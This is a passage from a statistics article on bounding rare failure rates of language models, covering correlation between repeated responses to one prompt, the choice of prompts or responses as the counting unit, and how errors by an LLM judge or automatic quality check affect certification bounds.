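Let J be the number of prompts, m the number of responses to each, and $p_i$ the failure rate on prompt i. The responses to a given prompt are independent of one another, as they are when the software draws the tokens afresh each time. The evaluator may want to bound any of four quantities:

- the rate for one prompt, $p_i$, which matters if a product sends the same prompt over and over;
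- the mean rate over a fixed prompt set, $\bar p=\frac1J\sum_i p_i$;
- the mean rate over the population of prompts from which the evaluator drew the sample, $\mu=E[p]$;
- the chance of at least one failure in h responses to the same prompt, $A_h=E[1-(1-p)^h]$, which matters if a user can regenerate an answer or an attacker can repeat a request.

The 3,000 clean responses give a different 95% upper bound for each.

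| Target | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Rate for any one of the 100 prompts | 9.5% |
| Mean rate over the 100 prompts | 0.10% |
| Mean rate over the population of prompts | 2.95% |
| At least one failure in 30 responses to a new prompt | 2.95% |
| At least one failure in 1,000 responses to a new prompt | 63% |

The bound of 9.5% holds for all 100 prompts at once. If any prompt had a higher failure rate, its 30 responses would all be clean less than 5% of the time, so every response in the whole test would be clean less than 5% of the time too.

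The last bound is so weak because a failure rate too low to show up in 30 responses can still make a failure likely in 1,000. If every prompt fails 0.0998% of the time, the test has a 5% chance of finding no failures, yet 1,000 attempts at any one prompt have a 63% chance of producing at least one. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes the same limit for the chance that a model solves a problem at least once. If that chance is for many more attempts than were tested on each problem, the data support a useful lower bound, but the upper bound is close to 1 whenever the model never solved some of the problems in the test.

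The choice between the fixed set and the population depends on the claim. Ye recommends the fixed set for reporting a score on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, since anyone repeating the evaluation would reuse those problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from an unseen population, because the aim is usually to measure an underlying skill. Certification normally needs the population mean, because users will write prompts that nobody has tested. This mean describes only the population the evaluator sampled, which may differ from the prompts users write.

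### Why pooling is safe for the fixed set

Suppose the 100 prompts have different failure rates. The probability that all the responses are clean is the product of the probabilities for the separate prompts. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that the geometric mean of positive numbers is never larger than their ordinary average. Applied to the numbers $1-p_i$, it gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^{J}(1-p_i)^m\le(1-\bar p)^{Jm}.$$

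The right-hand side is the probability of a clean test if every prompt had the average rate. Unequal rates therefore make a clean test less likely. If the average over the 100 prompts is above the pooled bound of 0.0998%, the test comes out clean less than 5% of the time, however the failures are spread across the prompts.

When some responses do fail, the argument needs a theorem that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956. For independent trials, if a count is at least one below the expected number of failures, unequal failure rates never make that count or a lower one more likely than it would be under a binomial distribution with the same average rate. The observed count always meets this condition when the expected number is calculated at the 95% upper bound, which gives 4.74 expected failures after one failure and 6.30 after two. Ye uses the theorem to show that exact binomial limits remain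 valid for a fixed benchmark, under the same kind of condition.

The pooled bound can be wider than necessary for the fixed set of prompts. In the extreme case where half the prompts always fail and the other half never do, every repetition of the test gives exactly 50% failures. The result has no sampling error, but the binomial formula gives it the largest possible variance.

### Why pooling is unsafe for new prompts

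For the population mean, the evaluator first draws a prompt and then collects m responses to it. The probability that all m are clean is the average of $(1-p)^m$ over the population. This function is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average. The probability of a clean test is therefore

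$$\bigl(E[(1-p)^m]\bigr)^J\ge(1-\mu)^{Jm}.$$

Variation between prompts now makes a clean test more likely than the pooled calculation assumes, so the pooled bound can be too low. Suppose 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do. The mean rate is 1%, ten times the pooled bound, but a random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of the prompts that fail. If just over 0.1% of prompts always fail, the pooled bound is too low about 90% of the time.

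This population is also the worst possible one. Since $(1-p)^m$ is never larger than $1-p$, the probability of a clean test is at most $(1-\mu)^J$, the same as for J prompts with one response each. Setting this to 5% for J = 100 gives the bound of 2.95%, which holds for every population of prompts and any number of responses per prompt.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Most populations lie between equal rates and all-or-nothing prompts. The intraclass correlation measures where. It is the correlation between the outcomes of two responses to the same prompt:

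$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

The correlation ρ between responses to the same prompt is 0 if all prompts have the same failure rate and 1 if each prompt either always or never fails. If one response to a prompt fails, another response to it fails with probability $\mu+\rho(1-\mu)$, where μ is the overall failure rate. When failures are rare, this is close to ρ, so with a correlation of 0.1, further responses to a prompt that has produced one failure will fail about one time in ten.

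The observed proportion of failures among Jm responses has the variance

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{Jm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would estimate the population mean equally precisely. With 30 responses per prompt and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so 3,000 responses give the same precision as about 769 independent ones.

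Miller introduced the corresponding correction, clustered standard errors, to language-model evaluation. The method comes from the social sciences and needs no separate estimate of ρ. If $s_{ic}$ is the score of response i in group c and $\bar s$ the overall mean, the squared standard error is essentially

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\Bigl(\sum_i(s_{ic}-\bar s)\Bigr)^2.$$

The clustered standard error adds the deviations within any group of related trials before squaring them, so it exceeds the ordinary standard error when outcomes within a group tend to be similar. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. By that measure, the questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, where 250 mathematics problems each appear in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88.

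Several studies from 2026 report correlations between responses to the same prompt. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompt templates. The figures given for this study are for a typical model under the more detailed template. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, recorded whether models with web search recommended a particular professional when asked for one.

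| Study | Responses per prompt | Correlation | Design effect | Responses | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 5 | 0.744 | 4.0 | 495 | 124 |
| Żatuchin | 20 | 0.258 | 5.9 | 2,400 | 407 |
| *The Granularity Gap* | about 25 | 0.171 | 5.15 | 8,830 | 1,716 |

These values may not apply to rare failures, because none of the studies measured a rare outcome. In the last two, the responses to each prompt come from several models, so the correlation partly reflects similarities between the models. The value for programming is high because most problems were either easy or impossible for a given model. On average, 80% of problems ended with five passes or five failures. The correlation may be different for harmful requests. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) cites research in which models frequently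 switched between refusing and complying with the same harmful prompt, which implies a correlation well below 1.

The correlation also depends on the temperature. At temperature zero, repeated responses are practically identical and ρ is 1. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can turn variation between responses into variation between prompts. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so each probability becomes 0 or 1 and the variance between questions triples. Lowering the temperature may also hide rare failures, since a prompt that fails 1% of the time at the usual temperature may never fail at zero.

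### How far pooled intervals miss

Zhou and colleagues compared the pooled Wilson interval with intervals designed for each target. The pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of 99 problems. They also simulated data resembling three of their models, with correlations of 0.59, 0.76 and 0.96. The pooled 95% interval covered the population mean in 72%, 67% and 60% of datasets, respectively, and covered the mean over the fixed problems in nearly all of them. Resampling whole problems, and then runs within each problem, raised coverage of the population mean to about 95%.

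The models in this experiment solved between 31% and 87% of the problems, so passes and failures were both common and 99 problems were enough to estimate the variation between problems. Resampling is unreliable when failures are rare. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of coding agents, has 125 runs per configuration, five for each of 25 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Its bootstrap draws pull requests at random with replacement and recalculates the success rate. If every run succeeds, every resampled dataset also has a 100% success rate, so the interval is a single point. The paper warns that this reflects the sample and does not mean certainty about new pull requests. An exact calculation for 25 pull requests with no failures gives an upper bound of 11.3% on the failure rate, whereas treating the 125 runs as independent would give 2.4%.

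Clustered standard errors have the same defect when there are no failures, because every deviation from the mean is zero. Even when there are some failures, an interval based on the effective sample size can be too narrow if there are few groups. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated texts written by a limited number of people and found that accurate intervals also needed adjusted degrees of freedom, which widen the interval to account for the small number of groups. When each person had written a moderate number of texts, a bootstrap that resampled people and then their texts worked better than one that resampled only people, but its intervals were too wide when each person had written only a few.

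Ye found worse results for a different target, a smoothed version of the share of problems that a model can ever solve. A common method replaces each problem's true success rate with the observed proportion and bootstraps the result. Its coverage was clearly below 95% in 41 of 135 simulated settings. On data resampled from real model outputs, the lowest coverage was 0% with 32 responses per problem, 2% with 128 and 70% with 512. The method fails because of that replacement. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 72% chance of yielding no solution in 32 attempts, and every bootstrap resample of it then contains no solution either. An evaluator estimating the share of prompts on which a model can ever fail would run into the same error.

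Ye proves that the paper's own intervals cover any such target for every possible set of rates. The simulations had only 15 to 30 repetitions per setting, too few to confirm 95% coverage.

### Why a clean test cannot show the correlation

To estimate ρ, an evaluator compares how much the observed proportions differ between prompts with how much they would differ by chance. In a clean test every proportion is zero, so both quantities are zero. The most likely failure rate is also zero, whatever the correlation.

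The first failure adds little information about the variance between prompts. With a single failure in 100 prompts with 30 responses each, Zhou and colleagues' estimator of that variance gives exactly zero, because a positive estimate requires at least two failures on the same prompt. The other 29 responses to the failing prompt were clean, so that prompt doesn't always fail, but this gives no information about bad prompts outside the sample.

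The evaluator therefore has to assume a correlation, perhaps one measured on a more common kind of failure. Even a correct value doesn't settle the bound, because populations with the same ρ can differ in how often they produce clean tests. A standard assumption is that the failure rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, so that the number of failures per prompt follows the beta-binomial distribution:

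$$P(K=k)=\binom mk\frac{B(a+k,\;b+m-k)}{B(a,b)},\qquad \mu=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad \rho=\frac{1}{a+b+1}.$$

Here B is the beta function. The probability that m responses to a prompt are all clean is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}.$$

Another possibility is that most prompts never fail and the others all fail at one common rate, close to ρ. Of all the populations with a given mean and correlation, this one makes a clean test most likely, so it gives the weakest bound. The table compares the bounds from the two populations with the bound from a common shortcut, which computes the exact interval from the effective sample size. All bounds are for 100 prompts with 30 clean responses each.

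| Correlation ρ | Beta-binomial | Two kinds of prompt | Exact interval with effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 0.11% | 0.12% | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 0.22% | 0.32% | 0.39% |
| 0.25 | 0.39% | 0.75% | 0.82% |
| 0.5 | 0.75% | 1.50% | 1.54% |
| 0.75 | 1.37% | 2.23% | 2.25% |
| 1 | 2.95% | 2.95% | 2.95% |

The shortcut is only a heuristic. Kaur notes that the design effect corrects a variance, whereas the exact interval needs the probabilities of whole counts from a whole number of independent trials. An effective sample size of 769.2 therefore cannot be used as the number of trials. After a clean test, the shortcut is still cautious if the assumed correlation is correct. But if ρ is assumed to be 0.01 and is actually 0.5, the shortcut gives an upper bound of 0.13% when the data support none lower than 1.50%.

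Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual counts alongside one from a beta-binomial or similar model. The beta-binomial model is an assumption that can't be checked with a clean test, and for ρ between 0.25 and 0.5 its bound is about half that for the less favourable population. Zhou and colleagues fitted the model to half of their problems and predicted what share of the other half each model would solve in all five runs. The predictions were off by 7.9 percentage points on average, slightly more than the 7.7 points from using the share observed in the first half as the prediction.

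### Counting prompts instead of responses

The evaluator can avoid any assumption about ρ by counting the prompts with at least one failure and applying the exact interval to that count, with J as the number of trials. If the prompts are independent draws from the population, the count is binomial, and the interval covers $A_m$, the chance that a new prompt produces at least one failure in m responses.

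The upper end also bounds the mean rate per response, μ. A prompt is at least as likely to produce a failure in m responses as in one, so μ is at most $A_m$. This holds even if the responses to a prompt influence one another, for example through a shared memory. With 100 prompts, the bound is 2.95% if none produces a failure and 4.66% if one does.

This count treats a prompt with one failure in 30 responses like a prompt with 30. The betting method from the previous section can use the proportions instead. If $X_i$ is the share of failures on prompt i, a gambler who bets on no failures multiplies the money by $(1-X_i)/(1-\mu)$ after each prompt. Rejecting the rates against which the wealth reaches 20 gives the upper bound

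$$1-\Bigl(0.05\prod_{i=1}^{J}(1-X_i)\Bigr)^{1/J}.$$

With no failures, the bound is again 2.95%. One failure in the 30 responses to one prompt raises it only to 2.98%, and 15 failures on that prompt raise it to 3.6%. If all 30 responses to a prompt fail, the product is zero and the bound rises to 100%. As with any choice between valid bounds, the evaluator must choose between this formula and the prompt count before the test.

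Prompts from one template may also depend on one another. Kaur calculates that groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 would reduce the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal size. The evaluator can instead count the templates that produce any failure. This gives a valid bound for new templates, but with 500 prompts from 20 templates, the upper bound would be 13.9% even if the test found no failures. Similar dependence arises when one judge labels every response and repeats the same mistake.

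Comparisons between models require the same choice of unit. *Fixed or Deleted?* averages the runs of each pull request, then tests whether the signs of the differences between two configurations could be random. If only four pull requests differ, the two-sided p-value is at least 0.125, even when all four favour the same configuration. At least six must differ for the test to reach significance at the 5% level. When failures are rare, two models may easily differ on fewer than six prompts, even in a large benchmark. The paper also reports a test that matches individual runs, but warns that it overstates significance because it treats the runs as independent.

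### More prompts or more responses

For a fixed total number of responses, one response to each of many prompts gives the most precise estimate of the population mean. It also avoids correlation between responses to the same prompt, so the number of failures is binomial. If 3,000 responses to 3,000 fresh prompts include no failures, the upper bound on the population mean is 0.10%.

Repeating a prompt averages out the randomness of the responses but not the variation from the choice of prompts, so even unlimited repetition divides the variance by at most 1/ρ compared with one response per prompt. The median of this limit in Zhou and colleagues' data was 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow a typical model's interval by 14%. In an example of Miller's, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, ρ is one third. Two responses per question then cut the variance by a third and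 four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

Repeated responses can still be worthwhile if prompts are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of responses per prompt that gives the smallest variance for a given budget. If a prompt costs $c_p$ to write and check, and a response costs $c_g$, it is

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

In those data, running each problem more than once became worthwhile when a problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a response, and five runs per problem were the best choice when it cost about 88 times as much.

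For certification, the evaluator also needs to know how many clean prompts are required. For a tolerated population rate of 0.1%, the table uses the less favourable population with two kinds of prompt.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts needed if ρ = 0.1 | Prompts needed if ρ = 0.5 | Prompts needed if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 5 | 732 | 1,546 | 2,995 |
| 10 | 461 | 1,500 | 2,995 |
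| 30 | 314 | 1,498 | 2,995 |

If ρ = 0.1 and each prompt costs as much as ten responses, the cheapest of these plans uses ten responses per prompt. Its total cost equals that of 9,220 responses, compared with 32,945 for one response per prompt and 12,560 for 30. With ρ = 0.5, the cheapest plan uses five per prompt. These savings depend on the assumed correlation, which the evaluator cannot check from a clean test. Without that assumption, the test needs 2,995 prompts however many responses each one gets.

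Repeating prompts is more useful for the other targets. More responses per prompt are the only way to narrow a bound on a fixed prompt set or a single prompt, and they are needed to measure the risk from repeated attempts. Zhou and colleagues think repeated runs are mainly useful for showing how much of the variation comes from prompts and how much from responses. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, then using the rest of the budget on new problems. In a rare-failure test, the pilot would have to use a behaviour that fails often enough to estimate ρ.

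### When the unit is unclear

A published count is hard to interpret if the report doesn't state which target it concerns. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents in business software, is explicit about this. It runs every task five times and states that its interval reflects variation between runs on a fixed task set. It also gives the share of tasks that the agent solves in all five runs. One minus this share estimates the chance of at least one failure in five runs. More generally, if prompt i has $k_i$ failures in m responses, an unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one failure in h responses, for h up to m, is

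$$\frac1J\sum_{i=1}^{J}\left[1-\binom{m-k_i}{h}\bigg/\binom mh\right].$$

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, the source of the earlier count of 4 in 328, is less clear. Kaur reads the four cases as prompts, so the interval of 0.33% to 3.09% is for the chance that a prompt produces at least one harmful response in five attempts at temperature 1. Users receive single responses, but the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

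If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses. The card also reports that the model gave a bad answer to one of them in about half of the samples. That means two or three of the five, which narrows the total to between 5 and 18. The observed rate per response would then be between 0.30% and 1.10%. An evaluator who divided the four prompts by 1,640 responses would get 0.24%, which is below that range.

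The prompt-level upper limit of 3.09% also applies to the mean rate per response if the 328 prompts were independent draws from the population of interest. Calculating a tighter interval requires the number of harmful responses to each prompt. Kaur's reporting template therefore includes the trial unit, the number of responses per prompt, a failure count in the same unit as the number of trials, and an estimate of the correlation or an upper limit on it.

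## Errors made by the judge that labels failures

All the bounds so far assume that every label is correct. When a test has thousands of outputs, evaluators usually use a judge to label them, often another language model, and it misses some failures and flags some harmless outputs. The false flags make a rare failure look far more common than it is. Because the judge also misses failures, a test in which it finds none is less reassuring than it looks.

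### False flags and the Rogan-Gladen correction

Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of true failures it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs it flags. If the true failure rate is p, the expected share of flagged outputs is

$$p_{\text{flag}}=s\,p+f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose 0.1% of outputs are failures, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 10,000 outputs there are about 10 failures, and the judge flags 9 of them. It also flags about 100 of the other 9,990. The judge therefore flags 1.09% of outputs, eleven times the true failure rate, and 92% of its flags are wrong.

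For rare failures, f affects the flagged share much more than s does. Lowering the sensitivity to 50% would reduce the flagged share only to 1.05%, while lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce it to 0.19%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-violating content. They write the judge's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set level, and they treat any sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until specialists have checked the flags that contributed most to it.

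Solving the equation for p gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$p=\frac{p_{\text{flag}}-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example, (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) recovers the true rate of 0.1%. But the numerator is a small difference between much larger numbers, so a slight error in f changes the estimate substantially. Estimating f as 0.9% gives a corrected rate of 0.21%, and estimating it as 1.1% gives −0.01%. People would have to check about 152,000 harmless outputs to estimate f to within 0.05 percentage points. Even if the evaluator knew s and f exactly, chance would make the estimate negative in about 18% of tests with 10,000 outputs. Replacing a negative estimate with zero makes it a possible rate but doesn't provide an upper bound.

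Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the flagged share, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change the measurement is meant to detect. The company keeps its actual rates confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the correction matters there.

Having people check every flag is simpler for certification. In the example, they would read about 109 outputs instead of 10,000. The number they read is roughly proportional to f. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they remove every false flag, and the number of confirmed failures is binomial with rate sp. Reviewers also need a precise written rule, because Pinterest's specialists found that false flags usually concerned borderline material.

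### What a clean result shows when the judge misses failures

Reviewing flags does nothing about the failures the judge missed. Suppose that a test of 5,000 outputs ends without a confirmed failure. The exact method puts a 95% upper bound of 0.060% on sp, the rate of failures that the judge catches. The bound on p itself is therefore

$$p_U=\frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{s}.$$

With a sensitivity of 20%, it is 0.30%, five times the bound for a perfect judge.

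Usually the evaluator has only an estimate of s. Suppose the judge caught 24 of 30 known failures. At 97.5% confidence, the exact lower bound on s is 61.4% and the upper bound on sp is 0.074%. Dividing the upper bound by the lower bound gives an upper bound of 0.12% on p. Each of the two bounds is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold at once with at least 95% probability. Dividing the 95% upper bound on sp, 0.06%, by the observed 80% would give only 0.075%, because it ignores the possibility that the judge caught an unusually high share of those 30 failures by chance.

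| Evidence about the judge's sensitivity | Value used | Upper bound after 5,000 outputs with no confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 100% | 100% | 0.060% |
| Known to be 80% | 80% | 0.075% |
| Caught 240 of 300 known failures | 75.0% | 0.098% |
| Caught 24 of 30 | 61.4% | 0.12% |
| Known to be 20% | 20% | 0.30% |
| Caught 2 of 9 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Caught 0 of 23 | 0 | none below 100% |

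The counts in the last two rows come from a working system. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders and has an automatic quality check. In one batch of test conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring kinds of defect, and the check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, but the check had not failed any of the conversations. The title refers to a pooled catch rate of about 18%. These counts mix kinds of defect with individual defects, whereas the formula needs the share of failed conversations that the check flags. The bounds in the table therefore only illustrate how little a clean result would mean with such a check.

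When the judge flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help, because its estimate is −f/(s − f), which is zero or negative for any sensitivity s above the false-positive rate f. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a check that never reports a defect gives no information about the true rate without independent evidence from human review.

Most of the missed defects in this system came from how the labelling process recorded and used the language model's findings, rather than from the model's judgement. The model scored each conversation on three qualities and could add comments. It commented on a suspected defect in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these comments described problems with the customer's cart or with confirming an order. It had no category for such problems, so it recorded 113 of them as faults of "brand voice". The check that decided whether a conversation passed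 did not use the scores or comments. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An evaluator therefore has to measure the sensitivity of the complete labelling process, including the final decision, because a test of the model alone would have missed this fault.

### Audits and calibration sets

To look for missed failures, an evaluator can have people read a random sample of the unflagged outputs. If 300 such outputs contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among unflagged outputs is 1.0%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 outputs with no failures, as many as a test without a judge. A small audit mainly helps detect a very poor judge. If the true failure rate is 1% and the judge catches only 20% of failures, an audit of 300 has a 91% chance of finding at least one missed failure. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance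 is only 21%.

Audits find more failures if they concentrate on suspicious outputs. Pinterest does this when choosing what its judge labels. It samples items with a probability that rises with their views and with another model's risk score, then weights each item by the inverse of that probability to keep the estimate representative. This raised the share of violations in the sample 6-fold to 11-fold compared with sampling by views alone. Relying too heavily on the score is counterproductive. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the score made the interval 46% narrower than sampling by views did, but the heaviest use made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

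If an audit finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is higher when reviewers concentrated on suspicious outputs than when they sampled evenly. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 outputs, half of them from the tenth with the highest risk scores, and find no failures. Any failures might all be in the other nine tenths, where the reviewers read only 1,500 outputs, so the upper bound on the overall rate is 0.18%. It would be 0.10% if they had drawn the 3,000 evenly from all outputs.

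Measuring sensitivity requires known failures, which are scarce. At a failure rate of 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 random outputs to find 30. Showing at 97.5% confidence that sensitivity exceeds 90% takes at least 36 known failures, even if the judge catches all of them. Evaluators can reduce the reviewing by collecting failures from older models, provoking them with attacks or writing examples themselves, but they must then assume that the judge catches the new model's failures at the same rate.

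Human labels also contain errors. When Zhang and colleagues had two annotators label the same 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8 of these. If reviewers miss subtle failures when they label the calibration set, its known failures are mostly obvious ones, and the judge's sensitivity looks higher than it is.

### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

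Several methods use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of judge labels without having people review every flag. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this into a certification test. If the true failure rate equals the tolerated rate p0, the judge should flag a share of $t=f+(s-f)p_0$. The evaluator estimates s and f from the human labels and certifies the system if the flagged share in the large set is below

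$$\hat t-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat t(1-\hat t)}{n}+p_0^2\,\frac{\hat s(1-\hat s)}{m_1}+(1-p_0)^2\,\frac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{m_0}}.$$

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge labelled, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of failures and harmless outputs in the human-labelled set. The three terms under the root account for chance variation in the flagged share, the estimated sensitivity and the estimated false-positive rate.

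Feng and colleagues simulated this test with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a tolerated rate of 25%. They also applied it to toxicity classifiers and to a chatbot's answers, using judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The false-certification probability stayed at about 5% or below. The test passed acceptable systems more often than a test using the 100 human labels alone when the judge was good, and less often when the judge was poor. It always did worse than a version given the exact values of s and f.

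The paper's abstract claims to control false certification in finite samples, but its theorem allows an additional error that shrinks only with the square root of each sample size, including the number of known failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 100 human labels have a 90% chance of including no failures, in which case the judge's sensitivity cannot be estimated. Small calibration sets are unreliable even for common failures. In four examples chosen to illustrate different outcomes, each with 25 labelled tweets, the same judge had estimated false-positive rates of 0%, 8%, 16% and 53%. With the 53% estimate, the test certified a classifier with a 41% error rate, although the limit was 30%. The paper suggests that rare failures may need Clopper-Pearson bounds instead of the normal approximation.

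The test would also need a very large number of human labels when failures are rare. Suppose p0 is 0.1%, the true failure rate is 0.02%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The formula implies that, even with unlimited judge labels, the evaluator needs more than 50,000 human labels for a 50% chance of certifying the system. If people instead label 6,294 outputs without the judge and the test allows up to two failures, the same system passes 87% of the time.

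Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating s and f separately. It takes the flagged share in the large set and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated the failure rate in the human-labelled set. A tuned version starts from the human labels instead:

$$\hat p=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar F_{\text{large}}-\bar F_{\text{human}}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the share of failures according to people and $\bar F$ is the flagged share in each set. The evaluator chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a judge that adds little information gets little weight.

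Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a larger variance than the untuned prediction-powered estimate, unless the judge is perfect, and that the best tuning lowers the variance further. They compared the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with human labels for 10% of the data. The 90% prediction-powered intervals had an average width of 0.27 to 0.30 with tuning and 0.35 to 0.44 without it, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for the Rogan-Gladen intervals.

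Their simulations start at a failure rate of 10%, so they don't cover rare failures. Their variance formulas give the following results for a failure rate of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 90% and unlimited judge labels. Each result is the variance divided by the variance from the human labels alone.

| Method | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 12.6 | 0.23 |
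| Prediction-powered, untuned | 10.0 | 0.20 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.93 | 0.19 |

When the judge's false-positive rate is 1%, the first two methods are much worse than ignoring the judge, because the number of false flags in the human-labelled set varies far more than the number of failures. Tuning prevents this loss but gains only 7%. The judge becomes valuable only when its false-positive rate is well below the failure rate. If the human-labelled set has no failures and neither set has any flags, the prediction-powered estimate and its estimated variance are both zero, the same defect as in the Wald interval.

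### Why asking the same judge again adds little

A language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same output, so evaluators often ask it several times and take the majority verdict. This helps only if the errors differ from one verdict to the next. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten verdicts per item from seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, and the study used human labels to identify their errors.

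On the set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the intraclass correlation between verdicts on the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts on one item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The fitted model implies that any number of repeated verdicts on an item would be worth at most two independent ones on that set, and at most 3.13 on any combination of judge, prompt and test set. Larger models showed no clear advantage. The study did not include judges of harmful behaviour, for which the correlations may differ.

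If a judge consistently misreads one kind of failure, taking the majority of repeated verdicts won't correct the error. In simulations by Zhang and Martinez, a single verdict was right about 86% of the time. The majority of ten verdicts was right 99.6% of the time when the verdicts were independent, but only 86.5% of the time when their correlation was 0.9.

Some statistical methods estimate a judge's error rates from repeated verdicts without human labels. Those that assume the verdicts are independent treat consistent verdicts as accurate. In all 42 combinations that Zhang and Martinez tested, such a method's 95% interval for the rate of wrongly accepted answers excluded the value calculated from human labels. A version that allowed for correlation between verdicts included that value in about 90% of cases on the balanced set.

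Different judges may make different errors. Two judges that each catch 80% of failures would together catch 96% if their misses were independent, but only 80% if they missed the same failures. In one policy area at Pinterest, a majority vote of three models from different companies matched the lowest false-positive rate among its members, which two of them shared, and had a higher sensitivity than either of those two. Its sensitivity was five percentage points below that of a single human reviewer. A majority vote can also discard a failure that only one judge notices, so if people review every flag, it is better to send them everything that any judge flagged.

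### When sensitivity does not carry over to a new model

Every correction here assumes that the judge performs the same on the test outputs as it did on the calibration set. Pinterest meets this condition by drawing its human-checked items from the same daily sample it measures. It also repeats the check when the judge changes, since the sensitivity of individual models in one policy area ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 above. An evaluator who picks the best of several judges should measure that judge's sensitivity on fresh examples, because its score on the original set is partly luck. Feng and colleagues also recommend this.

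A certification test can rarely measure the judge's sensitivity on known failures from the new model, because that model may have produced none. Failures from other sources may give a different result, since sensitivity can vary greatly between kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues found that the order-taking agent's check was better at catching defects visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than defects that depended on earlier turns, such as an item missing from the cart.

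Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures visible in one reply and 10% of those that depend on the whole conversation. If 80% of the calibration failures are visible in one reply, the judge's measured sensitivity is 74%, and 5,000 outputs with no confirmed failure give an upper bound of 0.08%. But if training has removed most of the visible failures from the new model, so that they make up only 20% of those remaining, the sensitivity falls to 26% and the correct bound is 0.23%. A larger calibration set with the same mixture would estimate the 74% more precisely but would not correct the error.

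To guard against a changed mixture of failures, the evaluator can measure the judge's sensitivity separately for each kind of failure and use the lowest lower bound. This requires enough examples of each kind. It doesn't cover kinds of failure missing from the calibration set, and probably only people reading the new model's unflagged outputs will find those.

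## Stopping rules applied to language-model evaluations

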